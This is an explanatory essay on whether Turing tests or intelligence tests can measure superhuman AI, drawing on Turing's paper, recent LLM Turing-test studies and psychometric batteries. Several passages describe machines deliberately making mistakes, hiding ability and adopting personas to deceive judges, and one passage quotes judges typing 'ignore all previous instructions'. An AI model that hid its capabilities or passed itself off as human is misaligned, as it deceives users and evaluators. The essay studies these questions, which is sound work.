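# Measuring superhuman AI with intelligence tests instead of the Turing test

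## What a Turing test and an intelligence test each report

A Turing test shows whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in text conversations with both. In an intelligence test, the examiner sets problems whose answers the examiner already knows, then compares the test-taker's result with those of other people. Researchers have tried to judge machine intelligence in both ways. Comparing machines with people was a natural choice when no machine came near human ability, but AI systems now outdo people at a growing number of tasks, and it is no longer obvious what either result means for them.

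### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too unclear to answer as it stood, with a game for three players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and questions them in writing, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away. A tries to make the interrogator identify them wrongly, while B tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth. At the end, the interrogator answers either that X is the man and Y the woman, or the reverse.

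Then a machine takes the part of A, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the part of B, so the interrogator only has to tell a person from a machine. Researchers run this form of the test today.

The questions can be about almost any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem in 15 seconds, and takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764, answering 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing later explains that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. Critics of imitation have emphasized that a good player may have to hide what it can do.

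A single verdict is weak evidence because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Turing suggested using several interrogators and compiling statistics. He also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, but he did not present this figure as a pass mark. Melanie Mitchell, a complexity researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, says in *Beyond Turing*, published in Communications of the ACM, that he never meant the game as a well-defined test.

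Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a modern Turing test. Judges exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for five minutes, then named the one they thought was human, stated their confidence and gave a reason. One judge, who chose wrongly with 87% confidence, wrote, "A had human vibes. B had human imitation vibes." The main result, from 1,023 games, was each system's win rate, the share of games in which the judge took it for the human. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, and 36% without that persona. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%, so at least some judges were not guessing.

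The drop from 73% to 36% came from the instructions alone, since the model was the same. The win rate also depends on the judges. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same persona, won 45% of its games against undergraduates and 65% against participants recruited online.

Passing a Turing test may reveal little about why the model passed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to identify ChatGPT 5.2, because Finnish makes up a small part of what such models learn from. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The study's score, right verdicts minus wrong ones divided by the total, was (17 − 16) / 36, or about 0.03, where 0 is the level of guessing and 1 is perfect identification, so the model passed. But the judges did worst when they relied on language, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human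 author. The result therefore reflects their mistaken ideas about how a machine writes as well as the model's skill.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got a contrary result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They followed Turing's instructions more closely than earlier studies had, and only one participant misidentified the machine. They used GPT-4, an older model, so the disagreement may be due as much to the model as to the stricter rules.

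Even a high win rate on a Turing test measures only how convincingly a model passes as human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human over the actual person 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how hard a problem the model could solve.

### How an intelligence test is made

An intelligence test starts from items, which are single questions or tasks with a right answer. Among the most popular are matrix puzzles. Pallentin, Danner and Rummel (2023), in *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ*, describe how they built a test of 48 such puzzles. Each is a grid of three rows and three columns with the last cell empty. Two or three rules, from a stock of eight, govern how the figures change from cell to cell, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from a list of candidates. Here is a small puzzle of this type:

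| Left | Middle | Right |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| ● | ■ ■ | ▲ ▲ ▲ |
| ■ | ▲ ▲ | ● ● ● |
| ▲ | ● ● | ? |

Every row has one cell of circles, one of squares and one of triangles, and the number of shapes grows by one from left to right. The missing cell therefore holds three squares. Designing the wrong options takes as much thought as designing the right one. Pallentin and colleagues made theirs by applying some rules correctly and breaking others, so that a wrong choice shows which rules a person missed. In this puzzle, a person who chose two squares would have found the rule for shape but missed the rule for number.

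Number series work in a similar way. Dunst, Benedek and colleagues (2014), in *Neural efficiency as a function of task demands*, took thirty of them from an existing test for a brain-imaging study, ten easy, ten medium and ten hard. They give one example of each:

| Series | Next number | Rule | Average difficulty of the ten |
|---|:---:|---|:---:|
| 25, 28, 27, 30, 29, 32 | 31 | add 3, subtract 1, repeat | −1.22 |
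| 16, 10, 15, 30, 24, 29 | 58 | subtract 6, add 5, double, repeat | 0.18 |
| 32, 34, 16, 38, 8, 42 | 4 | two alternating series: one halves, the other adds 4 | 1.57 |

Test-makers estimate each item's difficulty from people's answers, because an author's opinion of what is hard is a poor guide. They try the items out, record who solves which, and fit a statistical model that places items and people on one scale. A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Dunst and colleagues chose their series so that a group with an average IQ of 93 would solve about 80% of the easy ones and half of the medium ones. A group with an average IQ of 123 would solve about 80% of the medium ones and half of the hard ones. Many tests then present their items in order of difficulty. Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a classic matrix test, has five sets of 12 items ordered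 this way, according to *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty*.

Whether solving 31 out of 48 puzzles is a good result depends on how other people do. Test-makers therefore give the finished test, under the same conditions each time, to a norm sample, which is a large group of people whose results determine what a score means. According to OpenStax's *Measures of Intelligence*, the Stanford professor Lewis Terman tested thousands of children of different ages to find the average score for each age.

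The main intelligence test for adults in the United States today is the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, or WAIS-5. It is a battery of standardised tests that cover several abilities, including reasoning with words, solving unfamiliar problems, holding information in mind and working fast. The seven tests that make up the IQ take 45 minutes, according to the *WAIS-5 overview brochure* from Pearson, the publisher. Pearson collected the norms in 2023 and 2024 from a sample that matches the census on five demographic variables.

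### IQ as a rank

IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", because the score was once a child's mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100. Test-makers now rank a person's raw score against the scores of people of about the same age in the norm sample. They then convert that rank to a score on a bell-shaped (normal) curve with a mean of 100 and, usually, a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean.

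To turn an IQ back into a rank, subtract 100 and divide by 15. For an IQ of 130:

(130 − 100) / 15 = 2

An IQ of 130 lies two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.28% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so about 1 person in 44 scores that high or higher. An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the mean, which about 1 person in 6 reaches. These figures describe rank, not an amount of intelligence. A person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% more intelligent than a person with an IQ of 100, any more than a runner who finishes tenth is twice as fast as one who finishes twentieth.

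Because IQ is a rank, it changes with the comparison group. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, scored adults of all ages in the WAIS-5 sample against the norms for people aged 25 to 34. On those norms, people aged 85 to 90 had an average IQ of 77.8, which would put a young adult in about the bottom 7%. Compared with people their own age, the same performance is average and earns about 100. An AI system's IQ also depends on the human group it is compared with, but the system has no age group of its own.

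### General ability, validity and the ceiling

People who do well on one kind of test item tend to do well on others, even very different ones. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor, which he called *g*, explains this pattern. Researchers estimate *g* from the correlations between tests, and they treat some tests as better indicators of it than others. Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023) describe matrix puzzles as strong but impure indicators in *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*. Winter and colleagues report that theorists still disagree about whether a single overall number is useful or hides too much. The main caution for measuring machines is that *g* summarises how scores vary together among people, and a machine's strengths and weaknesses need not follow that pattern.

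The ability that a test is meant to measure is its construct, and the test's validity is how far the evidence supports reading the score as a sign of that ability. Pallentin and colleagues reported that scores on their matrix test had a correlation of 0.81 with Raven's matrices and a moderate one with final school grades. They also describe how validity can fail. On about half the items of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test-taker can find the right answer without seeing the grid, and so without the intended reasoning, by picking the option that has the most features in common with the others.

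Professional exams raise the same problem for machines. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that GPT-4's high marks on the American bar exam do not show that it can practise law as people do. The exam works for people because those who pass tend to have other abilities that a lawyer needs, but a language model that passes may lack them.

A test also has a ceiling, the highest level it can measure, and everyone above that level gets about the same score. One participant in the study by Pallentin and colleagues solved every item. A far more able person would have got the same score, and so would a machine more able than either of them. Ranking test-takers against other people also stops working eventually, because there are fewer and fewer people to compare them with towards the top.

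### Three meanings of "superhuman"

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* calls "super-human performance" a vague term. It could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or all of humanity together. In practice, people conflate three claims that need quite different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a system is above the human average, and a norm sample is enough to support it. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, from March 2026, proposes giving people and AI systems the same tasks and placing each system on the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults. But a representative sample will contain few, if any, of the best people in the world at a given task, so a system can outscore everyone in it and still lose to a specialist. It is more accurate to call this result "above the human average" and keep "superhuman" for systems that beat the best people.

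A stronger claim, that a system outperforms every person on one task, requires comparing it with the best performers. A widely used scale of AI progress by Morris and colleagues, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, uses percentiles of skilled adults instead of adults in general. It places the chess computer Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, at or above the 99th percentile. Its top level is for systems that outperform 100% of humans, such as the chess program Stockfish and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but none of these four systems could take the WAIS-5.

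The claim that a system outperforms every person on nearly all tasks is far broader. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "artificial superintelligence" for an even stronger claim, that a system outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As a rough standard, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. In June 2026, they judged that current models were superhuman in many respects but not general enough. An average over many tasks cannot show whether such a broad claim is true, because a system may be far above the best people on some tasks and below an ordinary person on others.

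People judge an imitation game, write an answer key and serve as a norm sample, so each test depends on them at a different point. Which kind of test is still informative once a system surpasses the people who set the test?

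## Deciding whether conversation can answer the question

A conversation test can measure a system that surpasses people only if better systems get better results. In the imitation game, this holds only up to about the human level. Beyond that, a machine does well only if it hides its superhuman abilities.

### A stronger machine has to hold back

In Turing's sample dialogue, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764, and after 30 seconds answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. A person who forgot to carry the 1 from the tens column to the hundreds would get exactly the player's answer, and might well take as long to do it. The mistake helps the player in the game because it looks like human work.

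Later in the paper, Turing added that if a machine made arithmetic mistakes on purpose, a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake. An answer of 48 would give the machine away as surely as the correct answer, 105721, given instantly. Playing well takes real skill, because the machine has to know what mistakes people make. But the judge sees only the wrong answer, 105621, and cannot tell whether the machine could have added the numbers correctly or whether it hid any other ability.

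People who build players for the game today work the same way. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own instructions for their Finnish test. They report that the instructions set the aim as "not to appear intelligent or helpful, but to appear credible" as an ordinary person, and included a warning against understanding everything too quickly. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes *Human or Not?*, an online game that drew over 1.5 million players. The game's designers gave the bots slang, backstories and intentional imperfections, and had some of them leave mid-game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the published version of their experiment, Jones and Bergen report that they delayed every AI message according to its length.

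Judges in a Turing test reward a machine for hiding how much it knows. In Jones and Bergen's games, verdicts that cited a player's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. One judge explained a choice by saying, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones lists "fallibility" among the human traits that a well-instructed model can show. *Learning to Play* (2026) argues that the test discourages highly intelligent behaviour, since a machine that looks inhumanly smart will lose.

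### No scale above the human level

A small model makes the difficulty exact. Put ability on the IQ scale, purely for convenience. Suppose that the judge compares the machine with a person picked at random, and takes as human whichever of the two is closer to the average of 100. A machine that shows an ability of 130 then wins only if its opponent is even further from the average, above 130 or below 70. About 2.28% of people lie beyond each of those points, so the machine's win rate is:

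2 × 2.28% = 4.56%

A machine with an ability of 70 has the same win rate. In general, a machine that is *s* standard deviations from the average, in either direction, wins a fraction 2 × (1 − Φ(*s*)) of its games, where Φ(*s*) is the share of people who score less than *s* standard deviations above the average. A machine that can hide its surplus ability does better, because it can always play at 100.

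| Machine's ability | Win rate if it shows all its ability | Win rate if it never shows more than 100 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 55 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 70 | 5% | 5% |
| 85 | 32% | 32% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 115 | 32% | 100% |
| 130 | 5% | 100% |
| 145 | 0.3% | 100% |

We can't work out how far above people a machine is from its win rate in the Turing test. If the machine shows everything it can do, its win rate peaks at the human average score of 100 and falls equally on both sides, so a 5% win rate could mean a score of 70 or 130. If it hides any ability above the human average, its win rate rises to 100% and stays there, so a perfect result fits any score of 100 or more.

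Real judges sometimes guess, and they consider much more than ability. If half of all verdicts were guesses, the middle column would range from about 25% to 75% rather than from 0.3% to 100%, but the curve would keep its shape.

Jones and Bergen's results show this ambiguity. OpenAI's GPT-4o, playing without a persona, won 21% of its games, and ELIZA won 23%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4o can write working programs, while ELIZA matches keywords and turns the user's words into replies. Nobody could tell from the win rates alone which system was more capable. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, giving reasons such as "I don't think AI would be so rude".

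A machine can achieve a win rate above 50%, such as GPT-4.5's 73%, by being typical, even if it isn't superhuman. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each player with their own idea of a person and their own idea of an AI, and a machine can fit the first idea better than a particular human does. The same thing happens in the small model, where any machine within about 10 points of the average wins more than half its games because about half of all people are further away.

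Unlike win rates in the imitation game, Pac-Man scores rank players by how well they played, both below and above the human record. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) cites an AI system that scored 999,990 points, against an estimated 266,330 for the best human performance. Hernández-Orallo calls the ratio between them, nearly 4, meaningless because a game's designers set its points arbitrarily.

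### Judges, time and persona

Jones and Bergen's experiment also shows how much a win rate depends on the test conditions. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. In their four rounds as judge, participants met one control system (ELIZA or GPT-4o), one newer model without a persona, LLaMa-3.1 with the persona and GPT-4.5 with the persona. A typical round had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes. Jones and Bergen included the controls to check that judges were not just guessing, and ELIZA's win rate was well below 50% in both groups.

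Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave the models the game's instructions and recent news. The persona supplemented this information, and they chose it after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. They later ran a second experiment with 205 people from Prolific and games fixed at 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

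| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

The persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 41 percentage points among the undergraduates and 33 on Prolific. Jones and Bergen defend its use by arguing that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model without any would say it was an AI. That is reasonable, but it means the win rate measures a model together with its instructions, and better instructions can raise it.

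Undergraduates were better than the Prolific judges at identifying every system. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on common ground, such as the latest slang or good places for lunch on campus. Whether LLaMa-3.1 without a persona passed depended on who was judging. Prolific judges picked it as the human 47% of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing and counts as a pass, but undergraduates did so only 26% of the time, a clear failure. Yet the judges' age, knowledge of language models and use of chatbots had no consistent effect, so it is hard to say in advance who will judge well.

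Longer games have not yet made judges reliable. In the 15-minute experiment, where conversations had a median of 22 messages, judges still could not reliably pick out the person when the opponent was LLaMa-3.1 or GPT-5. The win rates of LLaMa-3.1 and ELIZA were both about ten points lower than in the five-minute games on Prolific, which may mean that the extra time helped judges a little, but different people took part. Judges in the Finnish games, which lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, also did no better than guessing, though they asked only about five questions each. Jones and Bergen think that tests of an hour or more might be harder to pass, but the evidence so far covers fairly short exchanges.

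Changing the medium can reverse the result. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a spoken Turing test in which judges took the best system in English for a human 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. In Chinese, the best system reached 36.6% and real speakers 70%.

Judges who know the person might also be harder to fool. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one team member's messages to build a system that imitated that person. The judges were the person's friends and colleagues. They picked the real person over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed with a friend imitating the same person, the judges picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from guessing, so the study doesn't establish how much familiarity helps.

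### A good imitator or a bad judge

As Hernández-Orallo points out, when a machine fools a judge, the machine may be good, the judge may be bad, or both. An ordinary Turing test cannot separate these explanations. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate them, using written answers instead of live chat. People and GPT models answered questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 judges then saw pairs of answers, one from a human and one from a model, and said which was which. The researchers measured the judges' success by *d′*, which is 0 for guessing and grows as a judge gets better at telling the two sources apart.

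People who had to find the AI's answer scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When they had to find the human's answer, their score fell from 1.10 to 0.27. But GPT-5's answers still contained clues that people mostly missed. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation could sort human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5 itself scored about 2 as a judge.

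*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in real conversations. The researchers gave machine judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games. The original human judges had been right in about 55% of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right in 89%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%. So GPT-4.5 passed with human judges but would have failed with these machine judges on the same transcripts.

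Machine judges have weaknesses too. The persona that fooled people also made the language models less accurate: Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96% accuracy to 59%, and GPT-5.5 from 93% to 58%. GPTZero was about as accurate with the persona as without it, but it was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, which both language models caught in every game. Hager and colleagues also warn that their best judges were newer than the models they judged and may have seen those models' writing in training.

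Hernández-Orallo wants machines to replace people as judges. He argues that the judge has to improve as the imitator does, or the test stops working, and that researchers can train a machine judge to keep pace. They already do this in generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces images, such as pictures of faces, while another learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other.

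Hernández-Orallo also wants tests to stop using people as the model for machines to imitate, and this change matters more for measuring superhuman ability. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 was identifiable by its dense punctuation, redundancy and lack of typos, which have little to do with how hard a problem it can solve. A judge that never missed such clues would give every machine a win rate of zero, however able it was. Better judges make detection more reliable but don't add a scale of ability, so he also proposes tests with no human judge and no imitation.

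### Replies in defence of the game

Turing saw part of the problem himself. He wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would give him away at once. He then asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection "a very strong one" but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine can nevertheless play the game well. He thus treated passing as sufficient evidence of thinking but not as necessary, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent. *Transcendence* (Kaas, 2023) gives the example of DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which cannot hold a conversation but plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi intelligently.

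This reply defends Turing's test against the charge that it is unfair to machines, but it doesn't make the test a measure of superhuman ability. Even if a pass is good evidence that a machine has some human ability, it doesn't show whether or how far the machine exceeds the human level.

One could try to make the test demand more ability by giving the machine something more capable than a person to imitate. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could mimic any machine that moves between distinct states so well that an interrogator could not tell them apart. Imitation therefore becomes more demanding as the thing imitated becomes more capable. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) applies the game to pairs of language models. One model practises on a copy of the model it must imitate, then tries to convince a separate copy that they are of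 the same type. The model being imitated can then be better than any person at many tasks. But a stronger model could still lose because of its style, and a weaker one could win if the conversation never reached anything difficult.

Another defence of the test is that the interrogator can ask anything. Turing compared the game to a *viva voce*, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would work as well in the sonnet line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and goes on to ask about Christmas and Mr Pickwick. Nobody can prepare an answer to every such question. Jones and Bergen see this flexibility as the test's advantage over fixed sets of questions, on which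 a model may do well because it has memorised the answers or found a shortcut.

Judges seldom use this freedom to look for intelligence. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Hernández-Orallo adds that open conversation is a poor way to measure ability, because two equally able players may face different questions and get different results.

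Free questioning keeps its strengths, however, even when the machine doesn't have to pass as human. Turing noted that an oral examination is the imitation game without player B, the person with whom the judge compares the machine. The examiner can openly ask the machine for its best work, so it has no reason to get a sum wrong deliberately. Psychometric AI, which judges machines by established tests of mental ability, doesn't require them to pass as human either, but it sets the questions in advance. An oral examination still needs an examiner who can recognise a good answer, which becomes difficult once the candidate knows more than the examiner.

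Kaas defends the test as one source of evidence among several. We judge from other people's behavior that they think, and he sees no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. If engineers opened up a machine that had passed and found only an enormous store of prepared replies, they would be right to withdraw their conclusion that it thinks, but this does not mean that they had to look inside before drawing it. Here Kaas follows the philosopher James Moor, who defended the test in 1976. Moor also believed that conversation lets a judge examine a wide variety of activities, directly or indirectly. Kaas disagrees, and concludes that a pass is evidence only of "a certain kind of intelligence".

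His main objection is based on Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. If we measure a bedroom's untidiness by the amount of clothing on the floor, someone can get a perfect score by gluing the clothes to the walls and ceiling. Similarly, someone trying to pass the Turing test will work on whatever persuades judges, which may not be intelligence. Jones and Bergen's experiment supports this objection, though they did not set out to test it. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making it better at solving problems.

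Jones and Bergen argue that a machine may fail for superficial reasons but cannot pass by cheap tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. ELIZA's low win rates support this, and holding a convincing conversation on whatever a stranger brings up does take considerable ability. Goodhart's law also threatens intelligence tests, since developers can train a model to do well on them. But in the imitation game, a strong machine that answers honestly will lose, and this defect would remain even if nobody tried to exploit the test.

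The imitation game is the right test of whether a model can make people believe it is a real person. Jones and Bergen call it a direct measure of this ability, which matters for fraud and the spread of false information. The judges should be human, because humans are the ones at risk. The model should use a persona, since a fraudster would use one. Differences between groups of judges can help show who is easier to deceive.

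The 73% result puts GPT-4.5 above the human average at seeming human, but does not establish that it is superhuman, even at deception. It beat ordinary participants who had no coaching, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these people might have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. To show more, researchers would need to test GPT-4.5 against the best human players and find out how good judges can become. The most accurate judges in the experiment typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", but Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics worked or whether better judges happened to choose them.

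## Choosing a battery of tests

An examiner who doesn't need a machine to pass as human can ask for its best work, but still has to choose the questions, and the score covers only the abilities they test. A machine that solves every matrix puzzle may be unable to recall a conversation from the day before, and one that recognises rare diseases may fail at puzzles with coloured blocks.

### Psychometric AI

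One proposal is to use every established test. Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, argued that their title question is hard because "intelligence" has had innumerable definitions. The tests used in psychometrics, the field that measures psychological properties, already provide a working definition. Bringsjord and Schimanski therefore began by calling an agent intelligent if and only if it "excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence". On this view, AI is the work of building such agents, which they named Psychometric AI.

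An early precursor was Evans's program ANALOGY, which in the 1960s solved geometric puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", common in IQ tests. It didn't lead to a lasting line of research. In a 1987 book, Fischler and Firschein doubted the whole approach because a machine would need special preparation for each task, since nobody could explain the task to it in conversation. Bringsjord and Schimanski accept this criticism of narrow tests but not of broad ones. In one part of the Wechsler scale, for example, the examiner talks with the test-taker and might ask why car tyres are rubber and not plastic, which a program that can only do geometric analogies couldn't answer.

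They then widened the definition to require at least solid performance on all validated tests of mental ability, including creativity and mechanical skill. One of their examples is the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, in which people list as many unusual uses for tin cans as possible and professionals score the lists by fixed criteria.

Their robot PERI (Psychometric Experimental Robotic Intelligence) was meant to master these tests one after another. It had a jointed arm with a gripper, a black-and-white camera, and software for speech and hearing. Its main success was on Block Design, a Wechsler task in which the test-taker copies a pattern with coloured blocks. Bringsjord and Schimanski could not print the real items for legal reasons, so they described a harder puzzle from a toy company. It has four cubes with 24 different faces in three colours, and wherever two cubes touch, the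 colours along the edges must match. PERI solved the hardest version in seconds, while a clever person can take several minutes or even half an hour.

PERI's program first stores a description of every face of every block. Given a pattern to copy, it checks whether a single block matches the whole pattern. If not, it divides the pattern into two pieces, then three, and so on, until each piece matches a block. It then finds an unused block for each piece, and the arm puts the block in place. The same laboratory built programs that solved new items from Raven's matrices without error by proving which option was correct.

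One critic asked whether PERI should have human limitations, since a machine that excels at IQ tests doesn't behave like most people. Bringsjord and Schimanski answered that a machine should do as well as it can, because its builders can easily "de-smart" it later if they want it to pass for a person. In the imitation game, by contrast, the machine has to pass for a person from the start. Another critic objected that "all tests" is not a definite goal. Bringsjord and Schimanski replied that PERI should eventually solve tests it had never seen, as long as the tests met the usual statistical standards.

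They also argued that an agent able to pass established tests would probably be capable of many other significant feats. PERI gives reason to doubt this. Its next task was Picture Arrangement, in which the test-taker arranges jumbled snapshots to tell a story. The block program was no help with this, and the team turned to earlier research on generating stories. The proposal therefore depends on requiring the machine to do well on all validated tests, including new ones. A machine that did so would be extraordinary, but success on five tests might come from five separate programs.

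No examiner can give every test, so in practice examiners choose between one kind of puzzle, a broad battery, and the tasks of a profession. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid ask whether researchers disagree about giving machines intelligence tests partly because they are thinking of tests that differ in breadth and type.

### A single kind of puzzle

A matrix-puzzle test is cheap to give and easy to mark. It requires little specialist knowledge, and its designer can make items harder by adding rules. All the items share a format, so a change in score is fairly easy to interpret. Puzzle tests for machines also include interactive games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3.

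An examiner who relies on a matrix test gives up breadth. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs. A matrix test is an instrument for one fairly narrow ability, the discovery of rules from examples. In the battery that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Definition of AGI*, this ability, called induction, is worth 4 points out of 100. A machine's abilities need not go together as people's do, so we can't infer from a perfect score on the puzzles how it would do on the other 96 points.

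### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues used Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory to decide what belongs in a broad battery of tests. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom.

The layers come from factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests by how closely people's scores on them rise and fall together. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know many facts, but are only slightly quicker than others at pressing a button when a light comes on, factor analysis would put vocabulary and factual knowledge in one group and reaction time in another. CHC theory draws on more than a century of such analyses. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that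 clinicians give to individuals have followed the theory, openly or implicitly, since about 2000.

Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities out of 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. The table shows their scores for two OpenAI models, with a typical task for each ability.

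| Ability | Typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fit a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
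| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to learn the context again in every interaction. Users work around this by putting everything relevant, such as a program's full code, into the text the model reads before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", which means using a strength to make up for a weakness. They think it fails when a task needs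 days or weeks of accumulated context, so a battery that tests only short tasks may miss the weakness.

The battery is a list of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions, so developers can't prepare a model just by training it on the questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and can reword an item to check whether the model had only memorised the answer. But two examiners may choose different questions and arrive at different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

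Equal weights are also a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability 10 points to reward breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. Their scheme weights some individual tasks oddly. Ten speed tasks share the 10 points for speed, so drawing circles quickly with a mouse counts as much as planning a sequence of actions, which is worth 1 of the 10 points for reasoning.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, credits this one with fixing its ten areas in advance. If a model does badly in one area, its developer can't drop that area without openly revising the definition. CHC theory is older than the dispute about AGI, but the weights and the adaptation of the tests to machines are not. The paper also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough.

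### What a total hides

A total score can hide large differences between systems. For example, an invented system called Steady is fairly good at everything, while another called Forgetful has full marks in nine abilities but can't store any new memories.

| | Steady | Forgetful |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Long-term memory storage | 8 | 0 |
| Each of the other nine abilities | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | **80** | **90** |

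Steady is the better choice for a month-long project, even though Forgetful has the higher total, because Forgetful would start every morning with no memory of the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this case, in which a system scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, and recommend reporting the scores for all ten abilities alongside the total.

The order of the two systems also depends on the weights, even if their answers stay the same. If memory storage has a weight of *w* and the other nine abilities share the rest, Forgetful's total is 100 × (1 − *w*), while Steady's is 80 whatever the weights. Forgetful leads by ten points when *w* is 10%, the two are level at 20%, and Steady leads above that.

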